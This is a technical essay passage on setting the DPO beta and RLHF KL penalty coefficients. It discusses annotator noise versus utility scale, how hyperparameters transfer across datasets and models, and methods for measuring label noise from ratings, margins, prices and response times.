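The paper's Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, show how much the settings affect quality, while regret does not. For the 4-billion-parameter model on Dolci, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the better model wins about 84% of the time. DPO's entire gain over the fine-tuned starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

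The two best settings differ in β alone at only one model size, 1.7 billion parameters, where the regret was 0.25 in one direction and 0.11 in the other. In the three cases with higher regret, the learning rate differs too, so the table doesn't show how much of the regret came from reusing β.

### Noise is one explanation among several

If the datasets differed only in annotator noise and labels were plentiful, a best β four times as large on UltraFeedback as on Dolci would mean that Dolci's labels are four times as noisy. Mahadik and colleagues didn't measure noise in either dataset, and several other explanations fit their result about as well as noise does.

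The best learning rates may differ between the datasets because the shorter runs needed higher ones. Training lasted one epoch, which took about 2,031 steps on Dolci and 469 on UltraFeedback. For the two largest models, the best learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is nearly the same, at 0.0020 on Dolci and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback.

Dataset size could explain the difference in β. In the earlier rough model of noisy labels, the best β is nearly proportional to 1/n when n, the number of labels that bear on each pair, is small. UltraFeedback has less than a quarter as many comparisons as Dolci, so it could need a β about four times as large even if their labels were equally noisy.

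How much the two responses in a pair differ in quality may also matter. When Wu and colleagues replaced the rejected responses in Anthropic HH with worse ones, larger values of β began to help, although the annotators had not changed. Response length could matter too, because the same change per token produces a larger margin on longer responses. Mahadik and colleagues truncated text at 4,096 tokens on Dolci and 2,048 on UltraFeedback.

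Both datasets shared the same reference policy at each model size. That policy had been fine-tuned on Dolci's example answers, so it was probably a more natural starting point for Dolci's comparisons than for UltraFeedback's.

The experiment also covers only one pair of datasets, with one training run per setting. All the best settings on Dolci used the smallest β in the grid. All the best settings on UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate, and four of the five also used the largest β. The true optima may therefore lie outside the grid, and could be further apart than they appear in the table.

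The choice of benchmarks adds some uncertainty too. When Mahadik and colleagues randomly resampled the eleven benchmarks, the same setting came out best in only 48% to 71% of resamples, depending on model size, so I would not put much weight on exactly which setting won. The complete reversal for the two largest models is harder to explain by chance.

### Moving to a different model

Comparing different models on the same dataset keeps the labels, and therefore their noise, constant. On Dolci, the best β was 0.01 at all five model sizes. In the larger grids that Mahadik and colleagues ran for each size, the best learning rates, from the smallest model to the largest, were 4×10⁻⁶, 8×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶, 1×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁷.

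This is roughly what we would expect if β depended mainly on the data and the learning rate mainly on the model. But 0.01 was the smallest β tested, so the best β could still be lower than that and vary with model size. Of three Llama models trained on the same data, two did best with a β of 0.01 and one with 0.02.

Combinations of learning rate and β transferred poorly between model sizes. A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 was the best shared setting for the two smallest models. It was almost the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model, with a regret of 0.997, but its regret for the 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.287. Size alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, and some of it may be chance because each setting was run only once.

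Models of similar size from different families didn't always give similar results either. Mahadik and colleagues compared the rankings of the nine settings on pairs of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.67 between the smallest Qwen3 and Llama models, but −0.40 between the two 8-billion-parameter models.

The best setting also depended on whether the developer wanted better chat or better skills. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best on the chat tests with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and on the skill tests with 4 × 10⁻⁶, both at β = 0.01. The four chat tests ranked the settings fairly similarly, but the rankings often differed from one skill test to another.

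### Validation loss and shortened runs

An easy way to retune would be to train at several settings and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. In Mahadik and colleagues' main runs, this gave an average regret of 0.53, about halfway between the best and worst settings. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss did worst of all on the chat tests.

Since DPO losses at different values of β aren't comparable, Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates within each value of β. Even with β fixed, low loss didn't reliably predict good benchmark scores. The rank correlations between the two were −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67, from the smallest model to the largest.

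The share of training pairs that the model ranked correctly did better on the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but failed on the others. Each comparison involved only a few learning rates, so these correlations are rough.

Comparing settings partway through training worked better. After 600 steps on Dolci, about 30% of a run, the ranking of the settings already correlated with the final ranking, from 0.63 for the largest model to 0.90 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing the best setting at 600 steps gave zero regret, while copying the best setting from the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave nearly the maximum regret.

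Mahadik and colleagues describe these early results as informative after 20% to 30% of training. For UltraFeedback, 20% looks too early. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the correlation for the chat tests was only 0.08 at that point, then rose to 0.72 at 30%.

### New reward models in RLHF

RLHF developers have to set a KL coefficient for each new reward model, and the best value changed in at least one documented case. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. They settled on a KL coefficient of 0.05 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but 0.0325 worked better with a 70-billion-parameter one.

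Annotator noise can't explain this change, because both reward models learned from the same UltraFeedback comparisons. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model is harder to exploit, so the language model can safely move further. A difference in reward scale could also explain the change. If the larger model's rewards had a 35% smaller spread, a developer would have to lower the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 to keep the same balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Ivison and colleagues didn't normalise the rewards, so the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

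They also report evidence that reward scale matters less than the theory implies. Their reward models had very different output ranges, yet they found PPO "quite robust to such variation", which is a reason to doubt that every change of scale causes trouble.

But that depends on what "robust" means. Their code subtracts the KL penalty before it rescales the advantages on each batch. The rescaling should keep training stable, but it doesn't restore the balance between reward and penalty when the reward scale changes. A direct test would be to double one reward model's scores, change nothing else, and compare the achieved KL and the quality of the final models.

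In Ivison and colleagues' runs, the best coefficient also depended on the benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 were highest at the lowest coefficient they plotted, while scores on a mathematics test fell.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, describes separate searches for two kinds of reward. With a learned reward model, the developers tried KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. With rewards from automatic checks of the answer, they tried 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. They also found that the best DPO learning rate for a 70-billion-parameter model depended on the mix of preference data:

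| Learning rate | Average score, first data mix | Average score, second data mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 millionths | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 0.2 millionths | 71.2 | 74.4 |

Using the first mix's learning rate on the second would have lowered the score by about 3 points. Other developers avoid this by tuning from scratch. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), for example, describes searching over four learning rates and two values of β separately for each preference dataset.

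### Comparing datasets at one fixed beta

Ivison and colleagues also used DPO to compare 14 preference datasets. They chose β = 0.01 after pilot experiments on two of them, HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic HH) and UltraFeedback. In the final comparison, HH-RLHF had the highest average score among the human-labelled datasets, and UltraFeedback had the highest among the synthetic ones.

HH-RLHF led its group by only 0.1 points, so its lead could easily be coincidence. UltraFeedback's lead was larger, and it also did best with PPO, so its labels are probably good. But results at one fixed β depend on both the quality of each dataset and how well that β suits it. Some of the lower-scoring datasets might have done better with settings tuned for them.

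### Cases where the coefficient hardly mattered

Some experiments show little sensitivity to the KL coefficient. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) reports consistently strong results from its reinforcement learning method at coefficients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Misjudging the noise scale by a factor of a few would have done little harm there.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to detect whether two questions mean the same thing. The preferred response was the correct label and the rejected one was the wrong label. Accuracy was 89.72% at β = 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5.

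We should expect roughly this from the task. With two possible answers, accuracy depends only on which one the model ranks higher, so doubling every margin doesn't change accuracy. A chatbot that writes long answers can go wrong in many more ways when it moves too far from its reference policy.

### Published coefficients

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that human ratings were highest at KL coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02, and that both 0 and 2 gave poor results. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists 0.001 for GRPO, which is at the low end of published values and comes from the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports the best results at 0.002, the smallest value tested, for a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training.

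| Source | Method | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | GRPO | 0.001 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | PPO | about 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO | 0.05 or 0.0325, depending on the reward model |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | DPO with new comparisons | 0.002 |
| Ivison and colleagues | DPO | 0.01 |
| Mahadik and colleagues | DPO | 0.01 to 0.04 |
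| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO | 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation |
| *Tulu 3* | DPO with log-probabilities averaged per token | 5 |

The last row looks extreme only because averaging shrinks the margins. Even without it, the DPO values range from 0.002 to 0.5, a factor of 250.

This range is not a reliable measure of how much annotator noise varies. On HH-RLHF alone, Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1, Ivison and colleagues used 0.01, and *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) lists 0.05. Since the dataset was the same, most of that tenfold difference must come from the models, the other training settings and how carefully each team searched.

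Even within one method and dataset, the number of epochs can matter as much as β. In *Tulu 3*'s early tests on UltraFeedback, cutting training from three epochs to one at β = 5 raised the average score from 53.4 to 57.3. Keeping three epochs and raising β from 5 to 15 increased it only to 55.7.

Software can also restrict the choice of β. AWS's documentation for customising models with DPO lists an allowed range of 0.001 to 0.1. A customer who needs a β of 0.5 for their data would have to limit training in some other way, such as by lowering the learning rate.

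### What to report beside beta

A published β is much more useful when reported with a few other numbers. The most important is probably the achieved KL, which shows how far the model moved. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the KL from 0.061 to 0.887 and the model's peak Elo rating from 357 to 1,122. The KL figures are approximate because they come from smoothed curves, but they show that a fiftyfold cut in β raised the KL about fifteenfold, which readers could not have predicted from β alone. Authors should also say whether they measured KL per token or per response.

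The table that reports β should also list the learning rate, optimiser, batch size and number of steps. It should include the grid of settings tried, because a best value at the edge of the grid may not be the best value overall. For DPO, it should also state whether the loss uses sums or averages of log-probabilities.

Developers using RLHF should report the standard deviation of rewards across the starting model's responses to the same prompt. A KL coefficient of 0.05 is a strong penalty if that standard deviation is 0.1 and a weak one if it is 5.

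An agreement rate is useful only with a definition of what was measured. If annotators each pick the better response 73% of the time, two of them agree on 61% of pairs, since they agree only when both are right or both are wrong. If a paper's "73% agreement" instead means that two annotators agree, each one picks the better response about 84% of the time, and the log-odds of picking it are 1.65 rather than the 0.99 that corresponds to 73%. The rate should also come with a description of any filtering or majority voting, since both inflate it.

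### How to retune when the data change

If a developer changes the annotators, the labelling rules, the reward model or the starting model, the old β is only a first guess. If both groups of annotators have labelled some of the same pairs, the ratio of their log-odds gives a better one, such as 0.062 instead of 0.1.

In RLHF, the developer can make a similar correction without new labels by scoring the same responses from the starting model with the old and new reward models, then comparing the spread of rewards within prompts. If both groups of annotators value the same things, the responses' utilities are unchanged, so a change in spread reflects label noise or how the reward models were fitted. If the spread falls from 1.2 to 0.8, a developer who used a coefficient of 0.05 with the old reward model should start at about 0.033 with the new one. Normalising the rewards on those responses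 makes the same correction automatically, but neither method is reliable if the new reward model fits poorly.

After that, a small joint search over β and the learning rate is worthwhile. Training nine settings to 30% takes as much compute as 2.7 full runs, and finishing the best two adds 1.4, for a total of 4.1 full runs instead of 9, plus the compute for testing the models. The developer should judge the candidates on several benchmarks that reflect the intended use, and extend the grid if the best setting lies at its edge.

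## What information would separate noise from scale, and would it settle the coefficient?

Developers could skip much of this retuning if they could measure the noise scale s and calculate β from it. Comparisons determine only the ratio of a utility gap to s, so measuring s requires other information, such as ratings against a fixed standard, prices or response times. Even with s measured, developers still need to know which λ to aim for before they can calculate β = λ/s.

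### Ratings against two fixed quality levels

Fang and colleagues combine comparisons with ratings of single responses. Each rating records whether the response reaches a lower quality level, τ₁, and whether it reaches a higher one, τ₂. Their model gives each response its own average utility u and noise scale s, which here is the standard deviation of Gaussian errors. The chance that a response reaches a level τ is Φ((u − τ)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

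Applying the inverse of Φ to the two pass rates gives two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two equations:

u − τ₁ = s·z₁ and u − τ₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then u = τ₁ + s·z₁. The table lists s and u for three responses, with the levels at 0 and 2.

| Response | Reaches the lower level | Reaches the higher level | z₁ and z₂ | s | u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
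| A | 97.7% | 50% | 2 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 84.1% | 50% | 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.5 and −0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In a direct comparison, annotators would split evenly between A and B. The ratings show that the two are equally good on average but that judgements of B are twice as noisy.

The distance between the levels is the unit of measurement. If that distance were really 10 instead of 2, every u and s would be five times as large and the pass rates would be the same. The noise scales of two datasets are therefore comparable only if both groups of annotators understand the levels the same way.

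The spacing also affects precision. Suppose 100 people rate a response whose utility lies midway between the levels. If the levels are two standard deviations apart, the estimate of s has a standard error of about 10%. If they are 0.2 apart, the standard error is about 34%, because few ratings fall between them. Fang and colleagues add that very high or very low levels are also uninformative, since nearly every response then gets the same rating.

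The method assumes that people make the same errors when rating as when comparing. An annotator in a strict mood may mark down both responses, which lowers their pass rates but doesn't affect a comparison between them. Ratings would then overstate the noise in the comparisons.

In simulations with known utilities and noise scales, the method recovered both, while a model trained only on comparisons did not. The method kept an advantage even when 40% of the ratings were wrong. The tests on real data are less informative about human noise because the ratings came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. These judges ran at temperature zero, which removes most randomness, so their ratings contain little of the random error that human annotators make.

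Fang and colleagues also set the levels at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each training set's scores. The unit therefore changes with the dataset, much as it does under reward normalisation, so values of s fitted to different datasets can't be compared.

The extra ratings helped on some tests. On MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per comparison, they raised a 3-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to 82.1%. But on a second benchmark the same model scored 56.3%, below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The external reward model's ratings may have carried over some of what it learned in its own training, which would raise accuracy even if the noise estimates were wrong.

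### Margins of known size

Comparisons can reveal s if annotators report more than which response they prefer. Suppose they say whether A is better than B by more than a margin m. With logistic errors, the log-odds of a yes are (u_A − u_B − m)/s. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* studies this model and proves exactly when such log-odds determine s.

The margins cannot determine s if they behave like differences in utility, that is, if you can give each response one number so that every margin equals the difference between two of these numbers. The next table shows three responses with utilities of 5, 3 and 0, judged with s = 2.

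| Pair | Utility gap | Log-odds with margins of 1, 1 and 1 | Log-odds with margins of 1, 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A and C | 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Adding the first two log-odds in a column and subtracting the third cancels the utility gaps, because 2 + 3 − 5 = 0, and leaves only the margins. With three margins of 1, the result is −0.5, which must equal −(1 + 1 − 1)/s, so s is 2.

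If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they also cancel, and the result is zero. A noise scale of 4 with utility gaps of 3, 5 and 8 would then produce the same log-odds.

Prompts in real datasets almost never meet the condition, because most have only one pair of responses and so no loop to add up. By the paper's count, 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 have a single pair, and none meet the condition. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts have a single pair, and 12 meet it. Even those 12 don't determine s, since the theorem requires accurate log-odds and margins of known size, while the dataset contains individual choices and strength labels from 1 to 3.

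The paper therefore estimates a noise-like scale for each prompt by pooling information across prompts. It trains five auxiliary models, each with a fifth of the prompts held out, and checks how well each model's preferences on its held-out prompts agree with the strength labels. A small network then learns to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt, and the final DPO run divides by that scale.

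With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the policy with learned scales beat ordinary DPO on 68.0% of 400 test prompts and 65.3% of another 800. With every scale set to 1, the same method won 62.0% and 56.6% on the same prompts. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rates were 21.6% with learned scales and 17.8% without. Each policy was trained only once, and a reward model judged the first two comparisons, but learned scales did better on all three sets of prompts.

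It is much less clear that the learned scales measure noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* warns that they may also reflect task difficulty or errors in the auxiliary models. In one of its examples, two prompts with identical data get different scales because that lowers the fitting loss. The method also forces the scales to have a geometric mean of 1 across the training prompts. If every annotator became twice as careless, this mean would still be 1, so a developer couldn't use it to decide how to adjust β for a new dataset.

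### Prices and lotteries

A payment changes the margin between two answers by a known amount. Suppose annotators pick answer A over answer B 88% of the time, but 73% of the time when B comes with a 50p payment. The payment lowers the log-odds of picking A from 2 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is worth 50p. Therefore s is 50p, and A's lead over B without the payment is worth £1.

In a second group, the same payment might lower the share choosing A only from 88% to 82% (log-odds of 1.5). Then s is £1 and A's lead is £2. Without the payment, the two groups would look identical.

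This calculation uses the alternative convention that Hess describes, which fixes the coefficient on cost and estimates the size of the errors.

The second group may be richer rather than more careless, though, so a pound may matter less to them. People who care half as much about money but judge just as carefully would have the same doubled figures, £1 and £2. In Hess's example of income effects, lower sensitivity to cost likewise raises the monetary value of every other attribute in proportion. Prices measure noise in pounds, but a developer who wants to compare the two groups still has to decide whether a pound should count the same for both.

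Economists also use lotteries to measure strength of preference. An annotator might choose between getting B for certain and getting A with probability p, otherwise C. Under expected utility theory, the two options are equally attractive when

p = (u_B − u_C)/(u_A − u_C).

This probability is 2/3 for utilities of 3, 2 and 0, and also for utilities of 15, 10 and 0, so we can't use a lottery to distinguish mild preferences judged carefully from strong preferences judged carelessly.

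Lotteries are more useful when noise varies between pairs, since noise doesn't affect the point at which annotators split evenly. In the earlier example where varying noise reversed the fitted ranking, the utilities were 2, 1 and 0. Annotators would split evenly at p = 1/2, which places B halfway between A and C. A's lead over C is therefore twice B's lead over C. Yet the log-odds are 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, so judgements of A against C must be ten times as noisy as judgements of B against C.

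### Response times and stated strength

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the running total reaches a boundary for A or for B. A stronger preference makes the total drift faster, and a more cautious person sets the boundaries further apart.

Suppose two annotators each pick A 73% of the time, but the first has twice the drift of the second and sets boundaries half as far away. The model predicts the same choice probabilities for both, but it predicts that the first will decide four times as fast on average. Response times can therefore help distinguish an annotator who has a strong preference and decides on little evidence from one who has a mild preference and waits for more.

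This works only if both people gather equally noisy evidence, because multiplying the drift, the boundaries and the noise in the evidence by the same number changes neither the choices nor the response times.

Response times also depend on reading speed and text length, so raw times are hard to compare between people. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. Under suitable assumptions, such rankings can determine utility up to a linear transformation, which gives the relative sizes of utility gaps but neither their unit nor s.

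On simulated data, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Results on human data depended heavily on the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals on MultiPref and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2:

- Agreement among the four annotators of each comparison improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model.
- Annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
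- Response times worked poorly, possibly because annotators also had to rate categories and write justifications while the clock was running.

Agreement between annotators, the signal that worked best, can't separate noise from scale because it depends on the utility gap divided by s, which comparisons already measure.

Stated preference strength may have the same limitation. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tested whether strength predicts an additional annotator's choice on HelpSteer3 pairs where the others agreed. When the others preferred a response only slightly, the additional annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When they preferred it strongly, all 2,065 additional judgements agreed. Strength labels therefore carry information, but "much better" may mean that the difference is important or only that it is easy to see, and the paper notes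 that its test can't distinguish between the two.

### Matching the annotators' choices

Suppose the payment experiment succeeds and a developer learns that s is 50p. Setting β to 0.5 then means λ = 25p per nat. The developer still needs a reason to choose 25p over 10p or £1.

One proposal would let the noise scale decide. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should write each response as often as people would choose it. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the model should write A 73% of the time when those are the only options. They call this preference matching, and its formula is

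π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum covers all possible responses. Since r equals u/s, noisier choices lead directly to more varied output.

KL-penalised RLHF produces this policy only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability and β is 1, so that λ equals s. If the reference policy writes A 1% of the time, training at β = 1 raises that to 2.7%, far below 73%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, −log π(y), which has no coefficient to tune. Alone, the bonus made a 1.3-billion-parameter model write unnatural text. Their practical version applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B, this version reduced the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 nats.

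Those figures are for β = 1, as the theory requires. The experiments also tested β = 0.5 and β = 0.1 by dividing the rewards by β, which brings back the coefficient that the theory had removed.

Preference matching makes sense for real disagreement but not for careless errors, and Xiao and colleagues limit it to prompts without a single correct answer. Developers can check whether a split comes from disagreement or error by asking the same people again once they have forgotten their first answers. People with settled but differing views would nearly always repeat their choice. If everyone instead preferred A but independently made errors 27% of the time, 73% would still pick A, but people would repeat their choice only 61% of the time.

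Even when annotators really disagree, the formula counts each wording of an answer separately. Suppose answer A has one natural wording and answer B has ten, and people prefer A to each wording of B 73% of the time. Preference matching gives the ten wordings of B a combined probability of 79%, so the model mostly writes the less popular answer.

### Treating the penalty as Bayes' rule

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) also treats alignment as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence.

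If r were the logarithm of the probability of that evidence, Bayes' rule would determine the coefficient. Rewards learned from comparisons don't behave this way, as the earlier example with a hundred labels showed, but ratings against a fixed level come closer. Suppose annotators rate A as good 90% of the time and B 45% of the time, and the reference policy writes A 1% of the time and B otherwise. Conditioning on one good rating doubles the odds of A, so the updated policy writes A about 2% of the time.

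That is a very small change, and a developer might prefer to condition on ten independent annotators all rating the response as good. This multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, and the policy then writes A 91% of the time. RLHF would reach the same policy with the logarithm of the pass rate as the reward and β = 0.1. The number of good ratings to require therefore takes the place of the coefficient. It has a much clearer meaning than β, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine it.

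A model's accuracy also depends on how it turns probabilities into answers. If the evidence makes it 86% likely that A is the better response, a model that always writes A is right 86% of the time, while one that writes A 86% of the time to match that probability is right only 76% of the time.

### Choosing by results

Developers can sweep β instead of measuring s, but they have to repeat the sweep for each new dataset or model. Skipping it can distort comparisons between methods.

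β-DPO, for example, beat ordinary DPO in its own paper. In the experiments of *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, it won only about 9% of comparisons with DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, and its answers were more than twice as long. The paper took its baseline settings from the literature or earlier work without retuning them exhaustively. A poor choice of settings could therefore explain much of that result.

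The best β also depends on whether the developer measures performance by win rate or by average utility. A model that improves every answer slightly has a 100% win rate against its starting point. A model that greatly improves half its answers and leaves the rest unchanged has a 75% win rate, counting ties as half a win, even if its average gain in utility is far larger.

### The exchange rate between utility and KL

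Suppose a developer knows every response's utility exactly, in units that everyone accepts. In the earlier bell-curve model, λ = 1 raises utility by 1 unit with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and λ = 0.5 raises it by 2 units with a KL divergence of 2 nats. Choosing λ = 1 means giving up one unit of utility to keep the KL divergence 1.5 nats lower.

Ratings, prices and comparisons of individual responses can't show whether that is a good trade, because KL divergence is a property of the model's whole distribution of responses. If the utilities captured everything that mattered, the best λ would be zero, since there would be no reason to stay near the reference policy.

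The usual reason for a KL penalty is that real rewards are wrong or incomplete, but the harm this causes per nat of divergence depends on what changes in the model's answers. A nat that makes answers shorter may be harmless, but the same amount of divergence may do a great deal of harm if it produces fluent falsehoods that the reward model overrates.

Developers can estimate the average hidden loss per nat for a particular reward model. Suppose it predicts a gain of 2 units at 2 nats and 4 units at 8 nats, but careful reviewers find gains of 1.9 and 2.5. The hidden loss has grown from 0.1 to 1.5 units over six nats, or about 0.23 units per nat, which would be a reasonable starting value for λ. A more accurate reward model would lower this figure even if the annotators and their noise stayed the same. The estimate leaves out anything the reviewers didn't assess, such as whether the model still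 gives varied answers, and developers have to decide how much utility to assign to it.
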